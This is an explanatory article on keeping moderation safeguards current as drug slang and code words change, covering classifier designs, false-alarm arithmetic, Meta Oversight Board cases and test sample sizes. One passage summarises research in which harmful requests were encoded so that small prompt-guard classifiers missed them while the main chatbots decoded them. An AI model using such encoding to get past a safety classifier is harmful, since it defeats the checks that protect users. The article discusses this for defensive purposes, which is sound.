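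| System | Misleading ads caught | Honest ads flagged | F1 on honest ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, policy in the prompt, no training | 96.7% | 47.6% | 64.1% |
| One model, trained on labelled ads | 93.4% | 26.1% | 75.3% |
| Two models, no training | 97.8% | 48.3% | 64.9% |
| Two models, only the policy model trained | 92.9% | 26.9% | 74.2% |
| Two models, full method | 93.3% | 19.5% | 79.3% |
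| Two models, full method, no real misleading ads in training | 93.6% | 22.0% | 78.2% |

Splitting the work made almost no difference until the models were trained. With the full method, the system flagged far fewer honest advertisements than the single trained model and caught about the same share of misleading ones. It did nearly as well when all the misleading examples in its training data were invented, so an operator might be able to prepare for a new kind of deception before collecting real cases.

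In one respect, the test was easier than screening everything on a platform. Judging from the published precision and recall, about 77% of the test cases were misleading after weighting, so the cases had probably already attracted suspicion. On a platform where most advertisements are honest, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test how their system handles a change of policy, which is the main advantage they propose. They also used the same large model for every role, so they did not measure how much a smaller policy model would save. For now, the system needs more model calls per advertisement than a single classifier.

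The design works well for frauds that change their story but still promise one thing and deliver another, because the policy can stay the same. It works less well for code words, because a summary can lose their hidden meaning, as with CaseLaw. The policy model can't recover that meaning even if its policy defines the word. The operator would have to retrain the content model, give it the definition or have it quote suspicious words.

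### Expert rules for scam calls

Scam callers mostly use ordinary language, but they keep changing their stories. *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for detecting scams in calls about jobs, ride-hailing and deliveries. Experts write rules that describe both scam calls and normal ones, and a language model applies them in three steps. It first looks for signs of a scam, then compares the call with the features of normal calls to reduce false alarms, and finally combines the results into a verdict.

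In a hypothetical example, one rule might be that a request for payment before a job starts is a sign of a scam. Another might be that genuine recruiters arrange interviews and don't ask for bank passwords. If scammers move from fake jobs to fake delivery refunds, the experts would write rules for refund calls and leave the model unchanged.

Ma and colleagues tested the framework on real and synthetic calls and report that it detected changing scams better than other methods while needing few labelled examples. They say that adapting it to a new kind of scam requires changing only the expert rules, but somebody must first notice the scam and understand how it works. Until then, the framework can detect the new scam only if it shares some features with old ones.

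Three steps of language-model reasoning for each call could be expensive for a large service. A follow-up paper, *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026), uses a lighter classifier based on cues that experts expect to remain stable. It argues that ordinary classifiers learn too much from the background story, which scammers can easily change, and too little from the deception itself. In the example above, the demand for payment would be a more durable cue than the mention of a job. A scammer could still replace it, for example with a request for personal data, and the experts would then have to add a cue.

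### When the main model knows more than the classifier

Operators usually want a classifier to be smaller than the main model, because it has to check every message. A smaller model generally stores fewer facts and may lack the meanings of rare slang terms. Without web access, the larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models correctly answered 14.2% of a set of difficult factual questions, and the smaller one 7.2%. Both answered most of the other questions wrongly instead of declining to answer.

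The difference may extend to slang. Okatsu and colleagues' Discord study tested the gpt-oss models that OpenAI used to make these classifiers, and the larger model understood more of the messages about cybercrime. But the two classifiers scored the same on OpenAI's moderation dataset, so an operator who compared them only on that dataset would conclude that the smaller one was just as good.

The gap is dangerous if the main model understands a request that the classifier has passed as harmless. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) encoded harmful requests so that the main models could decode them but small classifiers could not, and got harmful answers from several commercial chatbots. They did not use slang, but an unfamiliar code word could have the same effect without any technical skill.

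The main model may still refuse the request on its own, which is a reason to keep its refusals up to date even if it has a separate classifier. Checking the answer helps too, unless the answer is also in code. Once reviewers confirm a term, adding its definition to a small classifier's policy can enable the classifier to recognize it.

Another approach is to let the classifier use the main model's knowledge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes probes, very small classifiers that take the main model's internal calculations as their input. If the main model represents "bars" as a drug in a particular sentence, a probe may be able to detect that even though the probe itself contains no knowledge of slang. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained for, so replacing the main model means training a new probe.

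### Keeping the versions compatible

Developers may update a system's components at different times. The main model might date from June, the classifier from March and the keyword list from yesterday. A new main model may correctly interpret slang that the old classifier misses, or phrase its answers differently from the output check's training examples. Copies of a list can also differ. Ofcom acknowledged that platforms may keep blocking a web address for a time after the supplier removes it from the list.

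Ahmed and colleagues' results show that even two models trained to work together can become mismatched. After the first round of improvements to the content model, the system's F1 on honest advertisements fell from 74.8% to 72.3%, then rose to 79.3% in the next round. The researchers attribute the fall to a temporary mismatch between the summaries and the policy model. An operator who improved one model and released it immediately could therefore make the whole system worse.

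Each additional check also uses more computing power, and it adds delay if the user has to wait for the verdict. An operator can run several checks on a message at once, but a check on the answer can't begin until the main model has started writing. The extra computing and any delay recur with every message, including the great majority that contain no slang.

Keeping the classifier separate from the main model lets the operator test and undo an update to either one alone. The operator can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored messages, examine the verdicts that differ, and restore the old version if the new one is worse. Retraining may make the classifier worse at detecting older slang, but it won't change how the main model answers questions about cooking or tax. If the operator fine-tunes the main model instead, they have to check for changes in everything it does.

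Restoring an old classifier brings back the system's earlier behaviour only if the other components are the same as before. The operator therefore needs to record which versions of the list, policy, classifier, threshold and main model were in use together. In a system like Ahmed and colleagues', undoing an update may require restoring both models, because the old policy model learned from the old content model's summaries.

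## Testing an update, counting its false alarms and withdrawing it

Suppose sellers start calling counterfeit oxycodone pills "lanterns" (an invented example), and reviewers confirm this from public posts. People who write about camping or garden lighting also use the word often. An operator could add the new meaning to a safeguard by any of the three routes.

With retrieval, the operator adds an advertisement such as "Fresh lanterns, pressed blue, ships tonight" to the store as an unsafe example, along with safe examples about camping. With fine-tuning, developers train the main model on refusals of requests for help selling "lanterns" and on helpful answers to questions about real lanterns. With a separate classifier, the operator adds a definition to the classifier's written policy or retrains the classifier on labelled messages. In the table, "measured" means that an experiment supports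 the entry, "estimated" that developers gave a figure without timing it, and "reasoned" that the entry follows from how the system works.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning the main model | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Entries in the store (reasoned) | The model's weights (reasoned) | A list or policy, or the classifier's weights (reasoned) |
| How soon it takes effect | Minutes to hours (estimated) | Days to weeks (estimated) | With the next message for a list or policy (reasoned); after about eight hours of computing for the Swiss hate-speech classifier (measured) |
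| What else could change by accident | Verdicts on innocent messages that resemble the entry (measured) | Refusals and answers on unrelated subjects (measured) | Verdicts on older slang, if the classifier is retrained on new examples alone (measured) |
| How to test it | Compare verdicts with and without the entry (reasoned) | Check everything the model does (reasoned) | Run the old and new versions on the same messages (reasoned) |
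| How to undo it | Delete the entry (reasoned) | Restore the old weights or remove the add-on module (reasoned) | Delete the line, or restore the old classifier and the components that matched it (reasoned) |

The measured side effects come from experiments on other material, such as image prompts, hate speech and general requests to chatbots. These experiments show that side effects happen, but not how large they would be for one new drug name.

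The routes also differ in how much an operator has to withdraw at once. If developers train 40 new terms into a model together and "lanterns" turns out to be a mistake, restoring the old weights also removes the other 39. Deleting an entry from a store or policy removes only that entry.

### How a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

Take a service that handles 10 million messages, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of these flags 9,000 harmful messages. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000, it produces 99,900 false alarms. Its precision is

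9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%, so roughly 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. At 30 seconds per flag (an invented figure), reviewers would need about 900 hours to check them all.

The same filter would have a precision of about 99% in a test where half the messages were harmful. On the real mix of messages, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of innocent ones if it were to reach a precision of even 50%.

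A single new entry can noticeably lower a filter's precision. Suppose that 20,000 of the 10 million messages contain "lantern", only 100 of those are about pills, and the filter previously flagged none of the 100. Flagging every use of the word would catch all 100 but add 19,900 false alarms. Recall would rise from 90% to 91%, while precision would fall from 8.3% to 7.1%. If the filter instead used the surrounding words to catch 80 of the 100 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent uses, it would add 199 false alarms. About 29% of the new flags would then be correct, compared with 0.5% when flagging every use.

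### Street names with other meanings

Real street names can be just as ambiguous. Parker, Valdez and colleagues (2023), in *Results and Methodological Implications of the Digital Epidemiology of Prescription Drug References*, collected 204,068 tweets over three months by searching for street names of prescription drugs. A program sorted the tweets into 35 topics based on which words occurred together. The researchers then read 25 to 50 tweets from each topic to identify its subject, and found that many had nothing to do with drugs.

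| Street name | Drug | Unrelated use |
|---|---|---|
| skippy | Adderall, a stimulant | A brand of peanut butter |
| vike | Vicodin, an opioid painkiller | The Minnesota Vikings, an American football team |
| barb | Barbiturates, a class of sedatives | A fan of the rapper Nicki Minaj |
| oxy | OxyContin, an opioid painkiller | The stock symbol of Occidental Petroleum |

The largest topic, with 20,521 tweets, was about "percs", or Percocet. A topic about Vikings games was almost as large, with 19,027.

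The paper also reports that 34.3% of the topics reflected words with several uses, and it gives this as 69,995 tweets. That number is 34.3% of all the tweets, but the topics differed greatly in size, so it doesn't show how many tweets were innocent. The classification also has errors, such as a topic dominated by stock trading that appears under Percocet.

An earlier study, *Establishing a Link Between Prescription Drug Abuse and Illicit Online Pharmacies* (Katsuki, Mackey and Cuomo, 2015), comes closer to measuring precision. The researchers collected 2.19 million tweets containing street names over two weeks in April 2015. Three names, "speed", "reds" and "benz", brought in so many unrelated tweets that the researchers excluded them, which left 79,949. They then labelled 1,000 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to judge the rest. It classed 12.28% of the remaining street-name tweets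 as relevant to the non-medical use of prescription drugs, compared with 81.72% of tweets that used generic or brand names.

These shares are approximate because the street-name classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time in testing, but that error is much too small to explain the gap. Most of the noise came from a few very common words, so an operator can learn more from each entry's precision than from an average for the whole list.

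*Digital Epidemiology of Prescription Drug References on X (Formerly Twitter)*, a follow-up to Parker and colleagues' study, used a newer method that grouped the tweets more coherently, but interpreting how people discuss drugs by their street names was still difficult.

### Who pays for the mistakes

When a safeguard wrongly removes a post, the immediate harm is to the person who wrote it. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes one such removal in detail. The board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

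In early 2025 a Facebook user commented that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges". In January 2024 Meta had added the word to its slur list for Swahili-speaking markets as an insult to the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. An automated system removed the comment, and Meta recorded a strike against the user's account. The user appealed, but a human moderator upheld the removal.

The word spread during Kenya's 2022 elections, when it was aimed at Kikuyu voters. It later came to mean anyone who follows a politician without thinking. The board concluded that Meta should not have treated the word as a slur when the user posted the comment, and arguably not even when it listed the word. Meta delisted the word in July 2025, after the board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after it was posted.

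Appeals can miss bad entries when moderators follow the same list as the software. In the failed appeal, the moderator checked whether the comment contained a listed word, not whether the word belonged on the list. To find such errors, an operator needs some reviewers to judge what posts mean without first seeing the list.

Successful appeals don't prevent further wrongful removals unless someone connects them to the entry that caused the removals. In another case, Meta wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank, a store of images and videos used to find matching posts. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against the resulting removals and 98% of them succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the board. The board said that frequent successful appeals should prompt immediate action, and asked Meta to limit the time between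 identifying a suspect entry and removing it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false alarms.

Slur lists can also silence the people they are meant to protect. In a case about reclaimed Arabic words, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a post and asked the company to explain how it creates, enforces and audits its lists. The Board warned that without regular advice from targeted minorities, Meta could not write nuanced lists or give moderators proper guidance on exceptions.

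Educators and journalists report similar problems on TikTok. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Pase interviewed a sex educator who lost her account after TikTok repeatedly flagged her videos. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told Pase that TikTok sometimes flagged its videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. These claims come from the educator and the broadcaster, and the article doesn't include TikTok's reasons.

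Deutsche Welle and the educator now use algospeak. Deutsche Welle replaces letters with symbols or numbers. The educator writes "seggs" for "sex", though she worries that such spellings are harder for people with learning disabilities to understand. False alarms lead more people with nothing harmful to hide to disguise their words, which makes disguised wording a less useful sign of harm.

These cases don't show how often posts are wrongly removed, because the board chooses cases that raise difficult questions, and people whose posts stay up have no reason to complain.

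### Lists that sort entries by their innocent uses

An operator can reduce false alarms by choosing different actions for different entries. Meta does this with symbols used by hate groups, as the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) explains. A very short list contains notorious symbols, which moderators treat as violations in themselves. A much longer list contains symbols used mostly in connection with hateful groups or ideologies, and moderators remove these too unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion. Another very short list contains symbols with common innocent uses, and specialist teams examine the context in which these appear.

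The Odal rune is on this last list. It belongs to an old European alphabet, but the Nazis adopted it and neo-Nazis still use it. Meta removed a post that combined the rune with a swastika necklace, a rifle and a white supremacist slogan, but kept one that presented the rune as artwork and described its early history. The board agreed with both decisions. "Lantern" would belong on a list like this, because the word alone is almost no evidence of a drug sale.

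The lists still need maintenance. Meta told the board that it continuously updated the long list but had never completed a systematic audit of either short list. The board asked Meta to set out how it assigns symbols to the lists, audit every list periodically and remove symbols that no longer qualify. It also wanted automatic alerts when a symbol caused a surge of wrongful removals.

In its *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta committed only to assessing whether the audits were feasible. On alerts, it pointed to an existing system that detects when a bank entry starts matching innocent content more often. Staff then review the entry and decide whether to remove it.

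Caution about false alarms also has drawbacks. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority wanted Meta to add "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person, to its slur list. Meta had decided against this in 2023 because the word had historically been neutral and its similarity to other words could cause wrongful removals. The majority pointed out that the main Polish dictionaries now describe it as offensive. A minority wanted clearer evidence that the word itself creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation. Meta agreed to reassess the word, according to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated 2025).

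Some harmful uses get through for reasons other than vocabulary. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* concerns two posts that used monkey emojis to insult Black people. Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action, and human reviewers also left them up. Adding the emoji to a list would not have fixed this, because Meta had already detected the posts and then misjudged them.

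The board asked Meta to audit its classifiers' training data and update it periodically. Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, page updated April 2026) that it generally updates the data daily and continuously monitors the classifiers' precision. Precision alone can mislead. In Jin and colleagues' test on later tweets, precision rose while recall fell by more than half.

### A test before release

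To test an update for "lanterns", an operator needs four sets of messages, each aimed at a different failure.

| Messages | Example | Failure they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recent harmful uses of the word | "Lanterns back in stock, message for prices" | The safeguard hasn't learned the new meaning |
| Innocent uses of the same word | "Which lantern is best for a small tent?" | The safeguard now reacts to the word alone |
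| Harmful uses of older terms | An offer to sell "bars" | Forgetting |
| Ordinary requests | "Where should I store painkillers so children can't reach them?" | Over-refusal |

The recent harmful uses in the test should all date from after the newest message used to build the update. If the operator splits the messages at random instead, near-copies of one advertisement can end up in both the training and test sets, and the safeguard can pass by recognising the advertisement. The ordinary requests should include some about medicines, because an update about pills is more likely to affect those than to affect questions about cooking.

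The operator should set the pass marks first, then run both the old and new versions of the whole system. Testing only the component that changed would miss a failure elsewhere, such as in a fast first check.

Harmful messages make up a much larger share of the test sets than of real traffic, so the operator can't tell from them how precise the new version will be in service. To estimate that, the operator can run it on live messages for a trial period without acting on its flags, and have reviewers check a sample of them.

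Finding missed messages this way is harder. In the service described earlier, the filter left about 9.9 million messages unflagged, and 1,000 of them were harmful, so a reviewer reading them at random would find one harmful message in roughly 10,000. Reading only messages that contain "lantern" would be much faster, since one in 200 of them is about pills.

### How many examples a rare term needs

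A new code word may have only a handful of confirmed uses. If a safeguard catches all *n* of them, the lowest recall that is reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With ten examples, this gives 74%, so a safeguard that misses a quarter of such messages could still get a perfect score. The table also gives 95% intervals for a safeguard that catches 90% of the examples.

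| Harmful examples | Recall if it catches all of them | Recall if it catches 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | At least 94% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | At least 97% | 83% to 94% |
| 300 | At least 99% | 86% to 93% |

Ten examples are enough to reveal a severe failure, such as catching only one of them. About 50 can support a rough estimate of recall, the share of examples the safeguard catches, and distinguishing 90% recall from 80% takes 100 or more. If an operator can't find that many, it can combine the results for several new terms, but the average may be good even if the safeguard always misses one of them.

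Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in 2022, says that staff must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a term before deciding whether it is a slur. If 45 of 50 randomly chosen pieces used the term as a slur, the true share among all content containing it could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

These calculations assume the examples are independent. Fifty copies of one seller's advertisement provide little more information than a single copy, so the examples should come from different people and, if possible, different communities.

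Measuring false alarms requires a much larger sample because the acceptable rate is so low. To be 95% confident that a safeguard wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent messages, an operator would need to test about 3,000 of them with no false alarms. Innocent messages are easy to collect, though, particularly for an everyday word like "lantern".

Small differences between an old version and a new one can also be due to chance. If the new version corrects eight of the old one's mistakes but makes two new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

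### Expiry dates, owners and returning words

An entry needs a review date because a safeguard can keep working as designed after a word's meaning changes, as happened with "tugeges". It also needs an owner, a person or team who must decide whether to keep it when that date arrives. According to Meta's 2022 page, regional teams are responsible for keeping their lists current, and the lists are audited annually. Meta later said it holds extra audits around elections and crises. But it told the board in the Kenyan case that how often it held audits depended on its resources, and the 2025 audit of the Swahili lists began only after "tugeges" had been removed from them.

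Nobody has measured a half-life for drug slang, so an operator has to set review dates by judgement. An ambiguous word like "lantern" might need checking after three months, while a respelling such as "cokaine" could wait a year because it has no innocent meaning. If the rule's owner misses the review date, "lantern" should stop triggering automatic blocks, since each extra month could bring thousands of false alarms. The rule for "cokaine" can stay in force because it would cause few.

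At each review, the owner should read a fresh sample of messages containing the word. If harmful uses have become so rare that almost every flag is wrong, the word should no longer trigger a block. The number of flags alone isn't enough to decide this, because a sharp fall may mean that sellers have abandoned the word or that the safeguard no longer detects their use of it.

When an operator withdraws a mistaken entry, it should also repair the damage. It can search its records for every decision that depended on the entry, restore the affected posts and cancel the penalties. This is possible only if the system recorded which entry caused each decision, which is easier with a list or store than with a fine-tuned model.

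Retired entries are worth archiving, with their examples and the reason for their retirement, because old words can return. Sellers may go back to "lantern" once they notice that posts containing it stay up. People can also decide too early that a word has fallen out of use, as VICE News did with "reefer". Reviewers can keep checking a small sample of messages with retired words and reactivate an entry if its hidden meaning reappears.

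Reactivating an entry in a store or policy takes little work. A fine-tuned model is less predictable. It may still react to a word after the operator retires it, or may no longer recognize the hidden meaning when the word returns. With either method, the operator should repeat the release test with new examples, since sellers may now use "lantern" for a different drug.
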